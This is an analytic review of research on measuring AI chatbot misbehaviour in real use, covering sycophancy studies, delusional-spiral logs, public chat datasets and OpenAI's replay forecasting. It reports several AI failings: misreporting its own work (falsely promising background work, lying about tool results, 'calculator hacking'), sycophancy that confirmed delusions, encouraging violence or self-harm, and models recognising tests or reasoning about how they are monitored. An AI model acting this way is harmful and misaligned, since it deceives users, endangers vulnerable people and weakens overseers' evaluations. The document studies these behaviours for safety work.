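False positives are a bigger worry for the rarest ratings. The 0.076% figure amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the judge wrongly gave a severe rating to 1% of the conversations that passed the screener, it would produce about 1,100 false positives. A test on 50 conversations can't rule this out, because even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

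There is no evidence that the error rate was actually 1%, and some of the cluster descriptions are hard to dismiss. In one, the model answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. But the exact rate is quite uncertain, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

### Potential is not observed harm

The researchers measured potential because a transcript seldom shows a person's real values. They compare the situation to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates an opportunity for harm, but whether harm follows depends on how the doctor acts. Similarly, a person who has a chatbot write every message to a new partner could get a high rating for action distortion potential whether the messages misrepresent them or say exactly what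 they meant.

The ratings also partly measure users' behaviour. The definition of severe action distortion potential describes a user who outsources many decisions, so the rate could rise without any change in the model's behaviour if more such people started using Claude.

The researchers used separate classifiers to look for signs that harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because people can regret something without telling the chatbot. However, they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test these classifiers on, so false positives could also have made the figures too high.

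### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not use them to study change over a year. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps longer, and sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

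The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models are a plausible cause, but it continued gradually over several months. High-risk subjects also became more common, which explains only part of the rise, because rates increased within those subjects too. Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% to 6.3% of the total. A random sample of all traffic from each month would have removed this problem, but it wouldn't have separated the effect of new models from changes in who uses Claude and what they disclose.

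### Why users' approval can mislead

In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but it was well below average for actual action distortion, where the signs of harm often included regret.

The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a reply that challenged them. Still, if affected users had noticed and disliked what was happening, their ratings should have been lower.

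Developers often train language models using a preference model, which learns from human choices to score possible replies. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scored of up to 32 replies did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the preference model neither strongly rewarded nor reliably discouraged them.

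### OpenAI's search for unhappy users

OpenAI's search for unknown problems relies on users being displeased. Sheahan had judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had caused this and quoted the evidence. Models grouped the results into common themes.

The judges could find faults without a list of what to look for. Besides the repeated opt-in questions, they found a conversation in which ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and gave delivery times, then, after the user had waited for hours, admitted that it could not do the work. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and reported that all their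 data was gone. A test of the code alone could easily have missed the mistake.

Sheahan reports that conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. This makes worsening mood a useful place to start looking, but most violations could still be in other conversations. If 10% of conversations showed worsening mood and had twice the violation rate of the rest, they would contain only about 18% of all violations. The true share is unknown because Sheahan doesn't report the underlying rates.

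Stronger judges did better in OpenAI's tests, with GPT-5 ahead of the older models o3 and o1. But the test set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic, so a judge's precision on ordinary logs would probably be lower.

The search is worst at finding harms that users enjoy. A person whose delusion the model keeps confirming may grow happier, and the thumbs-up results suggest that this happens. OpenAI found some of its cases only by luck. In one, a user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT went along with increasingly aggressive tactics. The judge flagged the conversation because the user became anxious about getting a reply from her. If the user had stayed cheerful, the search would probably have missed it, regardless of how the girl felt.

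### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automated tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

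The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks this, combined with other changes, probably made the model more agreeable.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The model's sycophancy became clear in real-world use, even though OpenAI had already collected data from real users in a trial before release. The trial tracked ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which could not distinguish a helpful model from a flattering one. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good.

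### Large samples, missing outcomes

Developers' logs are most useful for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, because researchers can draw a representative sample of all the traffic from them. A collection of alarming chats can show only that the behaviour exists. The logs are also large enough to compare fairly small groups of conversations.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, of which about 38,000 asked for personal guidance. A judge found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the guidance conversations but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic therefore focused its training against sycophancy on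 relationship advice.

Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back (18%) than when they did not (9%). Anthropic thinks the pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, but conversation length could explain some of the difference, because both pushback and sycophancy have more chances to occur in a longer conversation.

Filtering for unique users stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it also prevents researchers from following one person over time. *Who's in Charge?* has the same gap, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations. They could not tell whether a severe case was a user's first such conversation or their fiftieth. Anthropic could link conversations by account, as its safety staff do, so this limit is mostly the company's choice to protect privacy.

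Neither study's transcripts could show what people did after they closed the chat. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but the transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Anthropic suggests interviewing users afterwards to find out.

Outsiders can also do little to check the results. *Who's in Charge?* provides its prompts and rating criteria, so other companies could repeat the study on their own logs, but nobody outside the developer can rerate the original conversations.

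Anthropic has since let some outside groups study its logs through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 it reported on a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the tool to study questions they had developed themselves. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and spanned a model release so that METR could compare use before and after. Anthropic paid for the runs, reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing the results, and published the aggregate data. This arrangement gives outsiders some say in what to study, but they would still need to see the conversations behind a cluster to check whether its description is accurate.

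## Donated and public conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies can read whole conversations if users share them. Some teams have offered a free chatbot in exchange for transcripts, others have gathered chats that people had published, and one asked people who had been harmed to donate their logs. These transcripts show the exact words of every turn in order, which Clio's summaries do not. But users decided whether to take part or what to publish, so none of the collections is a random sample of chatbot use.

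### WildChat

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. It offered the public free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection and release of their chats before starting. The dataset includes a scrambled code for each address, so researchers can link conversations that probably came from the same person.

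Only about 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten, but that is still roughly 38,000 conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website for trying out and comparing models, averages only 2.0 turns per conversation. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that it also has less metadata.

The free offer attracted an unusual mix of people. Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, accounted for about a quarter of the addresses. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening prompts asked for help with writing. More than 10% of user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters, mostly for sexual content.

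Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users, programming and creative writing made up about 36% of conversations in WildChat and 9% on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot has its own bias because it was attached to a search engine and people often used it to look up simple facts. Still, a habit that appears mainly in casual conversations could be much rarer in WildChat than in ordinary use.

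A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and contains huge spikes of identically worded prompts, apparently from programs that used the free chatbot to translate text or pick out names. A researcher who counted repeated phrases in the replies could be measuring one program's template. Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024. They also removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or were unusually active. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but produced about a fifth of the conversations.

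The mix of models changed too. About 76% of the original conversations used GPT-3.5. The team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 to save money, but from January 2024 GPT-4 conversations outnumbered GPT-3.5 ones. A month-to-month trend could therefore reflect the change of model.

Researchers then apply their own filters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, dropped those that consisted of an immediate refusal or carried an adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable tag, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These filters are reasonable for a study of ordinary tasks, but the sample can't be used to measure how often the model refused. It is a separate question whether WildChat can be used to predict how often a new model will misbehave in production.

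### ShareChat

Most chatbots let users publish a conversation at its own web address. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for such addresses. They retrieved 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounted for 72% of them and Claude for less than 1% (946).

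ShareChat reflects deployed systems more closely than WildChat does, because people were using the companies' own products. It also preserves some of what those products displayed, such as Claude's visible reasoning and Perplexity's sources. The conversations have a mean of 4.6 turns and a median of two. Yan and colleagues argue that ShareChat's users behaved more naturally because they didn't decide to share their conversations until afterwards, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that researchers would read theirs. This is probably true of most users, but some may have started a conversation to show it to others.

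The decision to share a conversation creates a bias of its own, because it can depend on what the model did. Suppose a chatbot behaves strangely in 1% of conversations, and people are ten times as likely to publish a strange conversation as a normal one. About 9% of the published conversations will then be strange. If Grok's users are more likely to post its strange replies than Gemini's users are, Grok will look worse even if both models behave strangely equally often.

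People also tend not to share embarrassing or intimate conversations, which may be one reason OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, about half the rate in WildChat. A person who confides in a chatbot every night is unlikely to publish the transcript, and if they did, the Internet Archive might never have saved the page. ShareChat also reports the number of users only for Perplexity, so it is unclear how many conversations on the other platforms came from the same people.

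### Logs from people who came to harm

Neither collection is well suited to finding rare and severe harm. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, instead obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and others had appeared in news stories. About half had come to believe in a scientific theory of their own, such as one for faster-than-light travel, about half had discussed at length whether the chatbot was conscious, and one died by suicide.

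The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, but the longest has 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for about 12%.

This design is useful for describing what happened in severe cases, which a random sample of a few thousand chats would almost certainly miss. It can't show how common such cases are, and it leaves out people who never recognised the harm, no longer had their logs or were too unwell to take part. The study had no medical records and no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show which behaviours distinguish harmful conversations from other long ones.

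A transcript can omit part of a conversation even when it comes from a complete log. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, because a user can regenerate a reply or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each tree. If a user had regenerated a cautious reply until a more agreeable one appeared, the analysed transcript would contain only the agreeable reply.

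### The codebook and the judge

The researchers wrote a codebook of 28 codes for user and chatbot messages, and a judge scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes. A message counted as positive for a code if its score reached a cutoff, which differed between codes. The judge saw each message with the three before it, which is enough to recognise a declaration of love. But if the user had set up a piece of fiction 20 messages earlier, the judge could mistake a character's lines for real beliefs. The researchers instructed the judge to exclude fiction, and revised the prompt many times to separate role-play from sincere statements.

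To check the labels, three people rated each of 560 messages. The judge agreed with the majority on 77.9% of messages, which is moderate agreement (kappa 0.566). The people did not agree much better among themselves (0.613), so the disagreement is partly because the codes are hard to apply.

Half of the 560 messages came from those the judge had flagged, and the other half were random. The random half better represents the errors in the logs as a whole. In that half, the judge flagged 49 messages, of which people confirmed 19, and missed six that people had marked. It flagged about twice as many messages as the human majority did (49 against 25), which suggests that many of the study's rates are too high. Its precision varied a lot between codes. In the full check, people confirmed 11 of 12 flags for romantic interest from the chatbot, but only 3 of 10 for encouraging or helping with violence.

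The main rates are averages across participants, so each person counts equally:

| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
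| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues group the first three under sycophancy, which appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages. Encouraging users and restating their points are common in ordinary chats too, so nobody can tell how far the 70% is above normal without applying the same labels to those chats. The claims of sentience are harder to dismiss, because a chatbot has little reason to make them in most conversations.

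For the most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every user message the judge had flagged. They confirmed that 69 of 81 messages (85%) expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and that 82 of 133 (62%) expressed violent thoughts towards others. Both counts are minimums, because nobody looked for messages the judge had missed.

### Which messages follow which

For each message with a given code, Moore and colleagues then checked whether a second code appeared at least once in the next three messages. They compared how often this happened with the chance of finding the second code in any three messages.

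After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One reply can have several codes, so these figures overlap.

The paper's text gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, but its chart gives 33.3% for that share and 16.7% for cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. The project's website, which cites the published conference version, has the same figures as the chart. The 17% in the text therefore looks like the discouragement rate, mistakenly reported as the encouragement rate.

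The 33.3% means that, for about 27 of the 82 violent messages, the judge labelled at least one chatbot message among the next three messages as encouraging or facilitating violence. The researchers had checked the users' messages by hand but not all of these replies, and people confirmed only 3 in 10 of the judge's flags for this code. Precision is probably better right after a violent message, where real cases are more common, but the true share could still be well below a third. Some cases were clearly real. When one user threatened to kill people at an AI company, the chatbot suggested trying to bring back his "AI girlfriend" first and taking revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

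Moore and colleagues also report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do so in the next three messages. This must be a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, because 7.4 times the base probability would be more than 200%. The judge found romantic interest from the chatbot in 45,086 messages, or 11.5% of the total, so the chance of at least one in any three messages is about 31%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to about 77%, or about two and a half times as high.

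Part of this increase may not be caused by the user's last message. Suppose one conversation in ten is a romantic role-play in which the chatbot declares its love in 60% of replies, whatever the user has just written, and it never does so elsewhere. It then declares its love in 6% of all replies but in 60% of replies to romantic messages, and this tenfold difference comes entirely from the kind of conversation.

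Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 people from the same project to estimate how users and chatbots influence each other. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too, and the effect fades with every turn. The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average, with its earlier delusional messages roughly tripling the odds that it would produce another.

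A version of the model in which the chatbot had no effect on the user fitted the data much worse. This is decent evidence that the chatbot did not merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway, but as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, the order of events cannot prove cause. If a conversation stays on the user's theory of physics for 50 messages, delusional messages will cluster even if neither side persuades the other. The judge could also create some of the clustering, because it reads the three previous messages when it labels each new one and may repeat an earlier mistake.

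### Romance and the length of conversations

Another finding of Moore and colleagues is that when either side expresses romantic interest, the rest of the conversation is more than twice as long on average. It is over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresents its sentience. It would be easy to conclude that chatbots keep people talking by professing love. The regression behind the figure has this form:

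log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The ratio of lengths is e raised to the power b. Because of the last term, the regression compares messages at the same relative position, which makes the result much less informative than it sounds. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, and one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. At the same relative position, "twice as many messages remaining" means the whole conversation is twice as long, including the part before the romantic message.

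Suppose half of all conversations last 100 messages and half last 200, for reasons unrelated to romance, and that any conversation turns romantic once it passes message 100. Every romantic message is then in the second half of a long conversation, so it has twice as many messages after it as a message at the same relative position in a short conversation, even though romance did not make any conversation longer.

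Romance may keep people talking, or long conversations may give romance time to develop. Lonely people may also seek out both. A better test would take one person's conversations that reached message 50 and check whether those that had turned romantic by then went on for longer. This would account for long conversations having more time to turn romantic and for stable differences between people, but not for differences in what the person wanted that day. Only an experiment that randomly varied the chatbot's behaviour could settle the causal question, and Mehta and colleagues consider such an experiment unethical where delusions are involved.

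### Survivor bias

A similar mistake is possible whenever researchers plot a behaviour against the turn number, because the people still talking at turn 50 are not the same group as those who started. Suppose 10% of users receive flattery in 40% of replies and stay for 100 turns, while the other 90% receive it in 5% of replies and leave after 10 turns:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Users still talking, out of 100 | 100 | 10 |
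| Flattery rate for the users who stay | 40% | 40% |
| Flattery rate for the users who leave early | 5% | None left |
| Average flattery rate | 8.5% | 40% |

On a graph, the model would seem to become nearly five times as flattering over the conversation, although its behaviour towards each user never changed. The bias can also hide a repetitive habit that drives people away, because the habit will seem to fade in later turns once the users who triggered it have left.

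Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of sentience are much more common in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, but survivor bias could also produce this result if people who enjoy such messages stay longer.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that between April and September 2024, the average Copilot conversation came to contain about 1.5 times as many user messages, and users' sentences grew longer by a similar factor. Most of the trend came from new users who had different habits from the start. Individual users barely changed, and moderately active ones sent slightly fewer messages per conversation over time, so the trend doesn't show that people were learning to use the chatbot.

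The simplest remedy is to compare early and late turns of the same conversations. In the example above, a researcher who kept only conversations that reached turn 50 would find 40% in both the early and late turns. The result would apply only to people who have long conversations, and it would still not distinguish a change in the model from a change in what those people write.

### The effective sample size

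The 391,562 messages are not 391,562 independent observations, because messages from one person resemble each other. Someone who is writing a novel with a chatbot will produce thousands of messages about the novel. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of messages per person and r is the correlation between two messages from the same person, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average participant contributed about 20,600 messages. Nobody has reported r for these logs, but if we assume a fairly low value of 0.05, the design effect is about 1,030. Dividing the 391,562 messages by the design effect gives an effective sample of about 380. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from 0.16 percentage points to about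 5.

The effective sample depends heavily on r. It is about 1,900 when r is 0.01 and 95 when r is 0.2. Once each person has contributed thousands of messages, the effective sample is close to the number of people divided by r, so collecting more messages from the same people hardly increases it. With r at 0.05, doubling the messages from the same 19 people would leave the effective sample at about 380, while doubling the number of people would raise it to about 760.

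The formula also assumes that everyone contributes equally, but here one participant sent 31% of the messages and two sent 48%. Allowing for this cuts the effective sample to about 130 if r is 0.05. Unequal contributions also make pooled rates misleading. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in about 21% of its messages across the pooled logs, but in only 9.1% for the average participant, because the behaviour was concentrated in a few very large logs. Moore and colleagues sensibly report the average across participants, and their error bars for conversation length allow for clustering by person. Even so, they have only 19 participants from whom to estimate how much people vary.

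WildChat has the same problem on a smaller scale. One prompt for producing sexual content appears 3,903 times, but only 211 users sent it.

Outsiders can recheck very little of the donated data, because the full logs remain private. Researchers can apply to use 725 anonymised excerpts for non-commercial work under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026). The team picked the excerpts for particular behaviours, so they cannot be used to estimate how common those behaviours were, even among the participants. They are more useful for testing other models. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, ran newer models on such excerpts and found that adding more of the earlier conversation made several harmful behaviours more common. Interviews can add the user's own account of what happened. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*,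 interviewed nine people who reported such experiences.

### Repeated empathy tactics

Public transcripts can also reveal milder habits, provided that researchers have a way to measure them. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, studied whether chatbots keep comforting people in the same way. They used a list of ten tactics, such as validating feelings, asking questions and giving advice, and trained a model to detect each one in a sentence. Their measure, called stickiness, is the probability that a tactic used in one turn returns in the next:

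stickiness = P(tactic appears in turn t, given that it appeared in turn t − 1)

One study took its chatbot conversations from WildChat and a smaller set of supportive dialogues. It selected English conversations of at least three turns in which someone sought emotional support. Although WildChat has more than a million conversations, the two sources together yielded only 322. The study compared these with 50 conversations between people.

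| Supporter | Pairs of consecutive turns | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 265 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,066 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 103 | 0.50 |

The models reused their tactics about twice as often as people did, yet humans and models scored nearly the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Such a measure can miss repeated tactics because a chatbot can give advice about a job in one turn and about a sister in the next without repeating any content.

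A high score can just reflect how often a model uses a tactic, and the models gave advice in 64% to 89% of turns. Longer replies also raise the score because they have room for more tactics.

Zhan and colleagues therefore compared turns that follow a use of the tactic with turns that do not, as *Old Habits Die Hard* did. The previous turn made little difference for humans but a large difference for the models, so the models' repetition cannot be explained only by how often they use each tactic overall. Some of it could still come from the users, because the human conversations came from a separate collection with different people. The detector is another weak point, because its final test used only human-written replies.

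Users may dislike the repetition. Stickier conversations went with less willingness to talk to the chatbot again, but the correlation was weak (−0.29).

All the chatbot logs come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current chatbots, though anyone with newer transcripts could calculate the same measure. Training also seems able to reduce the habit. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded a small model for varying its tactics as well as for empathy, stickiness fell by 26%, and a judge rated its replies more empathic than before.

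## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers' logs and donated chats record how a model behaved once people were using it. Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, is an attempt to get similar evidence before release. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, remove that model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement.

The method was developed because the usual safety tests are poor at predicting how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and may not include one that reveals a fault nobody expected. Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do.

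### How a replay works

The researchers first draw a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations with the model now in use. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest. Because they sample messages rather than conversations, a 40-turn conversation is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a two-turn one, so long conversations have the same weight in the sample as in the traffic.

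The candidate model then writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the real product. Williams and colleagues write this as X → Y, where X is the model that replies and Y is the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. When GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, the replay is written 5.4 → 5.2.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet in the codebook. The team adds any that matter, then freezes the judge's prompt for each category. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that the judge flags, with no further adjustment. If the company releases the model, the team runs the same prompts on real conversations with it to check how close each forecast came, whether its direction was right, and whether the audit missed any important new fault.

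Freezing the prompts stops anyone from adjusting the measurement to fit the forecast, but it can't reveal an error that affects both the forecast and the outcome. If a judge wrongly flags one clean reply in 10,000, it adds 10 per 100,000 to each. Several of the categories below have rates of about that size, so a forecast could look accurate even if most of the flags were false. The team reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

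### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

The main test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

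The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the final reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. One of the nine, "confirmation hacking", means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. ChatGPT did this in the conversation with eight opt-in questions.

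Williams and colleagues compared the replays with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in its system cards and launch decisions. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did in seven (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the replays were right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

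The gap of five cases is less impressive than it looks because three of them concern extremism. Every model scored zero on Challenging Prompts in that area, so the test predicted no change and was counted as wrong each time. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. A test on which every model scores zero is useless for forecasting, but a lead of two cases is weak evidence that replays do better where both methods make a prediction.

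The threshold of 1.5 times also applies to the actual change after release, which is unknown at the time of the forecast. A developer needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Based on the published rates, the replays predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the direction was right in ten of those 12, so such a forecast seems worth acting on.

### Predicting the rate itself

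According to OpenAI, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were much worse. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
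| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts in the first two rows were successful. Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the replay predicted. But the behaviours in the last three rows became more common, although the replay predicted they would become less common.

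Across all the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecast and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the GPT-5.2 rates.

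Williams and colleagues made the same comparison formally. They had registered in advance the prediction that the replay would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and they scored each forecast p against the number of replies K that the judge flagged out of N:

score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The replay scored lower, which is better, in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determined this result. The replay scored much better on lying about tools, but worse on fabricated facts by almost exactly the same amount, and worse on calculator hacking by more than half that amount.

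The replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern is automatic, because assuming no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. The pattern still matters for safety, because developers mostly want warning of large changes.

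The team registered the forecasts in the table on April 20, 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4 but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It had registered a first set on March 6, before the release, and revised it after making the replay more realistic. The first set did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin.

The team later found two mistakes in its baselines. One baseline used 74 instead of 267.7 as GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which made the assumption of no change look like a worse prediction than it was. Fixing the other mistake improved the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts. The replay still beat the corrected estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team warns against treating this as confirmation because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

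### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, is both the best evidence for the method and its worst failure. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a replay with GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour. The prefixes came from GPT-5, which did not have this behaviour, so a replay can reveal a fault that is absent from the original conversations. But this is one success, on a fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer or subtler.

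For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the prediction would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one. After release, researchers can separate the two by running a third set of replies, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own real conversations:

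| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 and real GPT-5.4 traffic | The environment |
| 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 | The prefixes |
| 5.4 → 5.2 and real GPT-5.4 traffic | Both |

The two errors multiply, so they can cancel. If old prefixes halve the rate of some behaviour and a faulty environment doubles it, the forecast will be right by accident.

Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, which implies that the environment alone accounted for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. Software is easier to fix than a change in what users do, but the calculator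 hacking forecast shows that a small technical mismatch can badly distort the result for a single category.

More recent prefixes should reduce the other error. The sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, nearly six weeks before the period in which the team measured GPT-5.4.

### Whether the model can tell

A replay should be harder to recognise as a test than a traditional evaluation, because a real person wrote the user's messages. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer prefixes from its own conversations and take a set of traditional evaluations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Other judges searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming" (any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it).

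| | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% | 0% to 26.8% | 0.84% to 76% |

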